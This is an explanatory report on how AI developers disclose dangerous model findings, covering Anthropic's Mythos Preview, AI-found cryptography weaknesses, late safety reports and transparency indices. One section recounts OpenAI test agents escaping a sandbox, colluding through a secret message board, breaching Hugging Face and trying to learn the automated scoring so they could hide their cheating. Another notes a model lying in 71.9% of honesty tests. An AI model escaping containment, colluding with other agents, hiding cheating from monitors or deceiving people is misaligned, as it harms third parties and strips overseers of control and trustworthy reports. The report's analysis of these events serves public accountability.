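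Most of the measurable benefit came from access to the model, and hardly any can be tied to the public announcement. Anthropic believes that Project Glasswing spurred other organizations to scan their code with models already on sale. This is plausible, but Anthropic gave no figures. AISI used its results to urge organizations to install updates promptly and control who can log in. That advice was already sound before the warning, as was the advice that followed OpenAI's forecast in December.

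### Could cheaper models have done the same?

The security company AISLE tested small, inexpensive models on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, recognized a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. One small model also worked out the main reasoning behind the OpenBSD flaw. Fort concluded that the system around a model, with its security expertise, mattered more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so it has an interest in this conclusion, just as Anthropic has an interest in the opposite one.

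The experiment was also much easier than Mythos Preview's task, because AISLE picked out the faulty code and asked the models to assess it, while Mythos Preview had to find it in a whole operating system. After a reader's challenge, AISLE gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. AISLE reported that only one recognized the code as safe every time, and three raised false alarms every time. AISLE's *System Over Model* later answered the objection about preselected code by having small models search entire codebases, where they again found the FreeBSD flaw. AISLE did not show that a small model could turn the flaw into a working attack without help.

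Results from curl, a heavily checked program for moving data across the internet, support AISLE's argument about finding flaws. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one more flaw, a minor one, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the surge in discoveries may be due in large part to Project Glasswing's spending. It still judged Mythos Preview a large advance in building attacks, the ability that had worried Anthropic most. The criticism therefore weakens Anthropic's most quoted claim, that the model found thousands of flaws, more than it weakens the company's reason for withholding the model.

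### Publicity, business and control

Like OpenAI's forecasts, Anthropic's warning could also serve as advertising. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, written six days after the launch, Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating the company's claims uncritically. He still thought the danger was real, whether it had arrived with this model or would come a few months later.

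Anthropic had commercial reasons too. The draft described the model as expensive to run, so a small group of paying partners may have suited the company. The leaked files also included plans for a retreat where the heads of large European companies would try unreleased Claude features.

Willison acknowledged that such warnings create excitement but thought this one was justified, because maintainers of major projects were already reporting a sudden rise in good AI-written bug reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, compared the case with GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI held back in 2019 out of general caution and that turned out to be harmless. He argued that Mythos Preview posed a specific danger, because if Anthropic had released it, anyone with a credit card could have obtained attacks on nearly all important software. That claim overstates what outsiders had confirmed by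 April, but independent tests since then support his distinction between general caution and a specific danger.

Schneier and Lie objected more specifically that Anthropic had not published how often the model raised false alarms, though it had reported that human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. The May update partly answered them with a larger sample, in which the results were less favorable. Of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical, reviewers found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were that serious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier still called the data "fishy", objected that almost nothing had been patched, and dismissed the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Security researchers have long accepted Anthropic's reason for withholding details of unpatched flaws, but that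 reason does not apply to totals and error rates, which the company could have published in April.

Schneier and Lie objected more broadly that a private company was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. Most of the first partners made common software, which the model probably handled best. Schneier and Lie worried about hospital devices, industrial controls and regional banks, where an attacker with specialist knowledge might use the model to find flaws that Anthropic's staff would miss. They wanted independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and paid access for academic researchers.

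The June expansion brought in hospitals and utilities, and Anthropic has since worked with the US government on who gets access. The government has also issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In April, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run projects like Glasswing, but in October, security teams that wanted to use a Mythos model directly were still applying to Anthropic.

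## How did Anthropic and OpenAI disclose the weaknesses their models found in cryptography?

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing could repair the flaws that Mythos Preview had found in their software earlier that year, but the only remedy for these weaknesses is to replace the cryptography. The companies told the US government privately, and the public learned of the findings in stages between December 2 and December 5. Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms.

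Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret over an open network, and lets a recipient check who sent a message or a software update. Each user has a private key and a matching public one. Working out the private key from the public one requires solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is far too hard. In RSA, a method from the 1970s, the problem is to split a very large number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and uses shorter keys. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists bank logins, private chats and Wi-Fi networks among the things cryptography protects.

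A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, though nobody has built one. The National Security Agency (NSA) makes and breaks codes for the US government. Its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines the term as a family of algorithms designed to withstand such machines. NIST, the federal standards agency, has published post-quantum standards, but adopting them is slow. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes an older NSA estimate that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system.

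### Six days of announcements

| Date in 2026 | Who spoke | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 30 | Anthropic | A model had found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards |
| December 2 | The NSA, alone and with two other US agencies | AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use |
| December 2 | Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI | They supported a faster move to post-quantum standards |
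| December 3 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | The discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published research |
| December 3 | The Financial Times | Anthropic and OpenAI were behind the discoveries |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI | They confirmed it |

On November 30, Anthropic published research on an attack on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic wrote that the attack had no practical consequences but lowered its long-term confidence in lattices. When the NSA issued its warning two days later, many people assumed that it referred to the same work. Otto (2026) linked the two in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Matishak and Martin (2026) were more careful in *Feds*, noting that the NSA had referred to "companies" in the plural and left its guidance on the lattice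 standards unchanged.

On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's paper and concerned other algorithms that are in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Its confirmation is valuable because it came from a second government, but outsiders still cannot check it.

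On the same day, the Financial Times reported the two companies' role in the discoveries. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Saturday's joint statement confirmed that report. The companies may have intended to disclose their role anyway, but by December 5 it was already public.

### What the joint statement reveals and withholds

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each posted the joint statement, which is five paragraphs long.

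| Question | The companies' answer on December 5 |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at each company, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| Which models? | Not named |
| What is weak? | The mathematics behind "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" |
| Which algorithms? | Not named |
| Did both companies find the same weakness? | Not stated |
| How serious is it? | Not an immediate threat to the public, with no measure of how much easier an attack becomes |
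| What is unaffected? | NIST's post-quantum standards |
| How did they find the weaknesses? | Withheld |
| When did they find them? | "In recent months", with exact timelines withheld |
| When did they tell the government? | "Promptly", with no date |
| What are they doing about it? | Moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner |

The companies also wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not explain how much of the work the models did and how much the researchers did.

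The migration date may be the most informative part of the disclosures. According to Matishak and Martin, an executive order from June set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the US government's most important systems. Google is aiming for 2029, Otto reports. Anthropic and OpenAI had also planned to take several years, but are now trying to finish within about seven months. Changing an entire company's cryptography that quickly is expensive, so the decision suggests that the people who know the details take the weaknesses seriously. It doesn't prove that the danger is imminent, since both companies are unusually attractive targets and may want to set an example.

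In their statement, the companies wrote only that there was no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took this to suggest that their technology is not close to completely breaking any form of modern cryptography, which is more reassurance than the statement gives. Johnson also points out that the companies have not disclosed whether the weaknesses merely undermine some mathematical assumptions or defeat an algorithm outright.

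### Why the missing dates matter

Outsiders cannot judge whether the companies reported the weaknesses promptly, because neither company gave the date of discovery or the date of its report. "In recent months" could refer to a discovery in September or in November. One company might have called officials within two days, while the other spent six weeks checking the result first. Both could describe their reporting as prompt, and the longer delay might be justified.

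The public also cannot judge how quickly the government acted, because it does not know how long officials had the reports before they issued a warning on December 2. Officials know when the reports arrived, but they depend on the companies to tell them when the models found the weaknesses. That date may be debatable, since a weakness can begin as a promising line in a model's output and take weeks to confirm.

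The companies gave no reason for keeping the timelines secret. An exact date might help a rival guess which model made the discovery and how long the work took. The month in which each company reported would reveal much less and be enough for a rough judgment.

### Two government texts on one day

The NSA signed two texts on December 2 that differed sharply in tone. In its own notice, reproduced in Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, the agency told owners of national security systems to accelerate their transition immediately. It wrote that the discoveries, alongside existing worries about quantum computers, presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

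The other text was a joint statement by the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. They assessed, in consultation with the companies, that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. Much of the statement was about American leadership in "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. The Rupture Brief, a little-known news site, reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two texts.

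The NSA's notice and the joint statement can both be true, because a threat can be significant without being immediate, and the joint statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. The two texts also had different readers. The NSA's notice was for people who run classified and military networks, where information may have to stay secret for decades. It warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. An attack that becomes practical in ten years is therefore already a problem for these readers.

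But the agencies did not explain any of this, and Otto's article quoted the "significant threat" sentence as if it came from the joint statement. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, was clearer, urging organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up and advising most others to take a measured approach. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reported that the prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that the risk could be serious, but called it neither imminent nor pervasive.

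### Rumors, markets and reassurance

With no algorithm named, people tried to guess which one it was, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected the main guesses. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said that the government's warning was serious, that Cloudflare had received a briefing, and that people should assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA had told operators to remove in its guidance and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but cautioned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They may call an algorithm broken when an attack is faster than it should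 be, even if nobody could carry it out in practice.

Officials have not confirmed any of these guesses. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA's guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and that none of those algorithms is approved for national security systems.

The guidance also suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet be upgraded. That advice would make little sense if the findings had broken RSA altogether, but it doesn't show whether they weaken RSA with shorter keys or 256-bit elliptic curves.

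That uncertainty mattered to investors because bitcoin's signatures, which prove that an owner authorized a payment, depend on elliptic curves. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), published by Axios on December 5, reported that bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply during the week while cybersecurity stocks rose sharply. It described that day's statements by the companies and the administration as a coordinated effort to calm people after a chaotic week. "Bank accounts are not being drained," a US official told Axios. "People don't need to hoard food." The White House promoted the companies' statement on X, along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton called on the companies to act responsibly, as they had committed to do in an accord with the White House.

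The effort had little lasting effect on bitcoin's price, at least that day. The Rupture Brief reported that the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Security specialists had been urging calm since Thursday. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cited experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to change algorithms quickly.

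Soghoian, who works on privacy and cybersecurity, worried more about panic causing a rushed migration, which costs more than a planned one and can take down important systems.

### How this differs from ordinary vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers usually follow a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, and the two sides agree on a period for repairs, often 90 days. The finder publishes the details once a patch is available or the time runs out. The deadline puts pressure on the maker to fix the flaw and guarantees that users eventually learn about it.

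The companies followed the first part of that practice and reported privately before anyone spoke in public. But an algorithm has no single maker who can fix it. Millions of products use the same few algorithms, and replacing them will take years. The US government was a reasonable first recipient, since NIST sets the standards and the government's own networks depend on these algorithms. Banks, browser makers and other governments also depend on them, and there is no public list of who has been briefed. The companies have not set a date for publishing the details.

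The government also has a conflict of interest that a software maker normally lacks, because the NSA both protects American secrets and reads other countries' secrets. Soghoian suggests the agency may already have known of the weaknesses and been exploiting them, though only people with access to classified information could say. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal flaws it discovers, but Soghoian thinks the process favors secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on mathematics. However, the NSA publicly urged people to abandon the vulnerable cryptography, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to keep exploiting it.

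Anthropic handled its lattice research differently, giving the results to the government and to the outside cryptographers of the Cryptography Incident Review Group before publishing them. The group judged the work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Anthropic could publish the work because the attack was impractical. The secrecy around the other findings may therefore mean they are more dangerous, though the companies may also have been cautious because the affected algorithms are already widely used.

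### Who should know?

There is a strong case for withholding the details, because replacing the cryptography will take years and publishing a method would help attackers long before most users were safe. Even naming an algorithm would narrow the search for a skilled team or a rival's AI model. The companies warned that labs outside the United States are also doing this research. They also argued that testing models on cryptography gives defenders time, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

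The companies also suggested that everyone can respond by taking the steps the NSA has laid out, which implies that defenders do not need the details. This is only partly true, because an organization with a limited budget has to decide what to replace first, and the details would affect that decision. If only 256-bit elliptic curves were affected, it could switch some older systems to RSA with larger keys for the time being. It would also help to know whether the main risk was to recorded messages, which an attacker could decrypt years later, or to signatures, which an attacker could forge only after the attack became practical.

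Critics object to who makes these decisions. The Rupture Brief objected that only two companies, and the officials they consult, now know which parts of the internet's cryptography are weak. Soghoian complains that NIST has said very little and that academic cryptographers have been largely silent. As he understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to the biggest event in their field if they spoke out.

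This is close to the power imbalance that Ball and Kokotajlo feared in 2024. Their proposal would have required the companies to disclose the new capability, but not to publish an attack. The December 5 statement roughly meets that requirement, since the public now knows that unreleased models can help find new weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

Security is a reason to withhold the method and probably the names of the algorithms. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the approximate dates, whether the companies found the same weakness, and which organizations have received briefings. Anthropic could have published hashes of its findings, as it did for unpatched software flaws in April, but the joint statement includes none.

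By December 6, according to Johnson, neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards. NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring algorithms that quantum computers could break. That timetable may unintentionally indicate which standards are affected, because cryptographers are likely to suspect any algorithms that NIST retires much sooner than others.

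## Which findings came out late, through a leak or not at all?

The public knows about o3's scores, the stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and the weaknesses in cryptography because somebody disclosed them. Outsiders can't examine findings that stay inside a company, so a list of announcements makes developers look more open than they are.

Counting only the capability crossings that are publicly known can overstate how often developers announce them, a form of selection bias. Suppose models cross ten capability thresholds in a year and their developers announce four. Someone who collects announcements will find only those four and calculate a disclosure rate of 100%, when the true rate is 40%. If a leak then exposes a fifth crossing, as a leak exposed Mythos Preview, the visible rate drops to 80%, which is still twice the true rate because only the companies know about the other five.

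The missing findings may also differ in kind from the announced ones, because a company gains much more from announcing a record in mathematics than from announcing that its new model lies more often than the last one. If so, even a careful study of the four announcements would give a wrong idea of what the models can do.

Outsiders can count model releases and check whether each one came with a safety report, so they can calculate the share that did. They can't calculate a similar share for the thresholds that models have crossed, because they don't know how many there are. The count of releases also leaves out models that companies never release to customers.

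### Late and missing reports in 2025

| Product | Released | First safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None planned | No report |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | By August 20, 2025 | Up to 42 days |

OpenAI first offered deep research to subscribers on its most expensive plan. On the day it opened the tool to cheaper plans, it published the system card with the "on the cusp" warning about biological threats. The card was on time if the wider launch counts as the release, but the first subscribers had by then been able to use the tool for more than three weeks.

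Google relied on a similar distinction, calling Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview" although anyone could use it. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report once the whole 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. The card was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and noted that it lacked results from attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous answers. He suggested that Google might not have finished its testing, or might have a new policy of holding back the results until every user had the model. A Google spokesperson called any suggestion of broken commitments "inaccurate", according to Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025). Google published a longer report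 in late June.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. They wanted the company to define deployment as when the public gets access, and to name the outside testers of each model. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported Google's reply that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK's AISI, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". However, the company told Time that it had shared the model with AISI only after the March release, so its reply, though accurate, did not answer a complaint about what happened before release.

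OpenAI openly declined to publish a report on GPT-4.1. Its spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch article excerpted by AllSides (2025). Kahn and Nolan objected that OpenAI had advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o, which had shown some risks in OpenAI's tests, though below its thresholds. Without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed a threshold. It probably had not, because OpenAI judged o3, a model it released two days after GPT-4.1, to be below "High" in every category, and o3 beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

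The case of Grok 4 is more serious, because the report showed results that people would have wanted at launch. xAI released the model on the evening of July 9 (Willison, 2025, *Grok 4*). Eight days later there was still no card, and xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether one existed. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called this "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

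xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on August 20, describes the model's expert-level biology as the area of highest concern. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, two versions of Grok 4 scored 60% and 71%, against 22.1% for human experts. On another test, which involves finding mistakes in biological protocols, they scored 47% and 44%, against 38.4%. xAI had put filters on requests about biological and chemical weapons, but the card does not date them, so readers cannot tell whether they were in place on July 9.

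### Delay and concealment are different claims

The dates in the table show delays, or in one case a refusal, but they don't show that any company withheld an alarming result. Grok 4 comes closest, since Hendrycks confirmed that xAI had done some testing before the card appeared. But xAI wrote that it was reporting on the versions "now available" to customers, so some of the scores may come from tests it ran after the launch. A late report can mean that the company hid something, had not finished testing, or had not written up the results. Unfinished testing is almost as worrying as concealment, because it means that the public got the model before the company knew what it could do.

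It is also unclear how many promises these companies broke. In 2023, OpenAI and Google promised the White House to publish reports for all new significant releases, but Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* notes that some people read this as allowing companies to publish a report after releasing the model. The promise also covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier, which gives some support to OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1. xAI never joined that promise, but it did sign the 2024 Seoul commitments, which included disclosing what its models could do and how it had assessed their risks.

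The lawmakers' proposed definition of deployment would remove most of this uncertainty. A developer that decides whether its own product is a preview, a frontier model or a significant release also decides when its promise applies.

### What the companies do in 2026

OpenAI now usually publishes a system card with a major launch. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated July 9, the day the models became generally available, and classifies all three as High in both biology and cybersecurity. The public had heard about the release in late June, when OpenAI announced that the government had asked it to stagger the launch for safety evaluations (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #76*).

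A report published on time can still be incomplete. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

Google's reporting was sparse in 2025 but has since expanded. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists separate cards for the main versions of Gemini and for small and specialized ones. But the page gives only the date each card was last updated, not when it was first published, so readers cannot use it to check whether a card was available at launch.

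xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026 and which now calls itself SpaceXAI, still seems to publish some cards after release. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, mentions that the model was already available to the public. For cybersecurity, the card gives two scores and concludes that Grok 4.20 does not substantially increase the risk because it does not exceed the current frontier. The card also gives Grok 4 a score of 55% on the virology test, lower than either score from August 2025, without explaining the change. The earlier card used only the questions without images, which may account for it.

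Grok 4.5 followed on July 8, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Park's trade-press report *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026) found no model card at launch, though one was online by July 17. SpaceXAI wrote that the card's main purpose was to detail the model's strengths and limitations, "to inform where this model is most useful", which makes it closer to a product guide than a safety report. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, online by August 13, runs to about 40 pages and has sections on honesty and on requests for help with weapons.

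There is less evidence on Meta. Critics found its April 2025 model card for Llama 4 about as brief as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2026, Meta's Muse Spark models appear in *Model Cards*, a Free Systems project that compares what AI companies disclose in their model cards. This suggests that Meta publishes cards for these models, but doesn't show how promptly.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 releases had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model. Only nine of the 857, or about 1 in 95, had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

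These figures go back to 2021, when safety reports were rare everywhere. The total is 857, so SemiAnalysis probably counted many minor models as well as flagships. A count of every small American model since 2021 might also look poor. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results.

There is some evidence of unpublished results in China. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that the research institute CAICT has found high risks in Chinese models but mostly published the results without naming the model, so readers couldn't tell which models were dangerous. In July 2025, for example, it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. Foreign governments can fill a few of these gaps by testing the models they can obtain. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, measured how easily attackers could hijack agents running on the Chinese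 model GLM-5.2, whose developer had reported no such results.

### What the indices measure

The best-known attempt to score developers' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Most companies submitted reports on their own practices. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered public information, using AI agents to help with the search.

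The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 2023's 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Among companies that also took part in 2024, Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29.

The scores of 58 and about 41 are not directly comparable. Stanford HAI, the university institute that reported the results, points out that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators. It also added companies, including xAI, which scored very low. Some of the decline is real, because Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published its computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

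The index is also a poor guide to late or hidden findings, because many of its points are for disclosing facts such as where training data came from. IBM's score of 95 does not mean that IBM would be quickest to report a dangerous model. The index's results on testing are more useful here. Wan and colleagues found that companies run many evaluations on their flagship models but often describe them too briefly for anyone to repeat. They also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

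Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index saw a persistent gap between developers' published frameworks and their actual safety practices (Future of Life Institute, 2025). They also criticized outside reviews of models as not truly independent. But they commended Chinese companies for practices that domestic rules require, such as incident reporting, so a low count of published test results does not fully reflect those companies' safety practices.

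xAI provided an unusually clear example of such a gap in August 2025. Its new safety framework set a limit of 50% on how often a model could lie in a standard test of honesty. A week after publishing the framework, the company announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, with a card that gave its rate as 71.9%. xAI argued in the card that this was not a serious concern, because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. The company had disclosed the finding, but it did not acknowledge that the finding broke its own rule, and readers had to put the two documents together themselves.

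Developers read the steps that reasoning models write out to catch bad behavior, which works only if the text reflects what the model is doing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 audit, proposes four measures of how well this works and checks whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish them. No company published all four, but each measure was published by at least one of them, so a company that leaves one out can hardly argue that reporting it is impossible.

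Some information now reaches governments and partners but not the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organizations, warns that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. Officials can act on the private reports they receive, but anyone compiling the public record cannot tell a finding disclosed this way from one that the company kept to itself.

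### Models that stay inside the company

A count of releases misses internal deployment. The best-documented gap is still the six weeks for Mythos Preview, which outsiders can measure because Anthropic put the starting date in the system card. One model is not enough to estimate the typical gap. If a company uses a model internally for six months and then replaces it, it may never publish a system card that gives the date.

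Outside evaluators can get more access, but the companies set the terms. METR's Frontier Risk Report examined the danger of losing control of AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A METR employee who worked on the report described the process on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to show in advance that each question was closely connected to that danger, so it could not make open-ended requests, such as asking for a detailed description of how a company trains its models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend of the employee compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owners about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

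The companies could also redact anything they wanted. For months, until they had finished redacting, only a few people at METR could see and discuss the information. Once more experts could discuss it, they raised a series of new considerations. The delay therefore affected the quality of the findings as well as their date. Everyone involved intended to publish, so this was not concealment in the usual sense.

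### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. System cards normally accompany a release, so the public might never have heard of this model without the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What outsiders could know |
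|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Nothing |
| July 5 | OpenAI opened a security investigation after an outage | Nothing |
| July 9 | OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card | OpenAI's newest public models were High in cybersecurity |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Nothing |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | An AI agent was responsible, owner unknown |
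| July 21 | OpenAI took responsibility | The agents were OpenAI's |
| August 5 | OpenAI staff spoke at the Black Hat security conference | The agents had worked together through a secret message board |
| August 26 | OpenAI, and METR with Redwood Research, published reports | The scale, the motives and the warning signs from May |

OpenAI's July 21 statement came soon after its own discovery. An internal alert on July 19 led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face on July 20. But Hugging Face had already published its own account and gone to the police by the time OpenAI spoke, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported. OpenAI would have had trouble keeping its part quiet, so the case is weak evidence of how it would have handled an incident that nobody else had noticed.

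OpenAI disclosed the incident about eight weeks after the first signs. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company acknowledged that an internal team had seen some of the behavior in late May and that early signals should have led to a faster response. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 investigation did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. Testing resumed, and within days the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI's system for monitoring the models' reasoning was not running on these tests. The company later estimated that the system's current version would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

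The delay is documented, but no public evidence shows that OpenAI's leaders understood the danger and hid it. The company failed to notice what its own agents were doing, and a duty to disclose would not by itself have fixed that. It is also hard to say when OpenAI first "observed" the capability, the trigger in Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal, because one team had seen the behavior in May but the people responsible for responding had not understood it.

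The public already had some idea of the agents' skill at hacking. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had classed as High on July 9, and agents running on Sol played a smaller part in the incident. The public did not know that agents would use this skill on a stranger's systems without being told to, and would organize themselves to do it. Even an accurate "High" designation would not have conveyed this, because a capability threshold measures what a model can do when asked.

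On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack. Outsiders learned the scale of the agents' cooperation only in late August, from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) and the reports themselves. METR and Redwood Research, another independent safety group, counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and some 700 of them took part in the attack. The two groups also found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that they could hide their cheating from it. Many news reports had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers to a test, but the agents already had a way to produce them.

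Without the outside review, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of its own failure. METR said the company's cooperation set an excellent precedent. OpenAI shared about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But it had asked the two groups to look only at July 7 to July 13. OpenAI is still the only public source on the warning signs in May and June, when it had its best chance to stop the agents.

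## Would existing laws have required these announcements?

Existing laws would not have required most of these announcements. They require public disclosure when a company lets outsiders use a model, and much of the information, such as o3's scores, came out before then. Today's rules would have required Anthropic to publish its biological findings on Claude Opus 4 on launch day, but they would not have required OpenAI to say anything publicly about o3 in December 2024, or either company to reveal the weaknesses in cryptography.

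California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's law and the first parts of the Illinois law take effect on January 1, 2027.

### Which companies and risks SB 53 covers

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later rounds of training. Most of the important duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. OpenAI and Anthropic easily exceed that amount. However, developers seldom publish how much computing power they used to train a particular model, so outsiders often have to guess whether an older one, such as o3, would have counted as a frontier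 model.

The law is about "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
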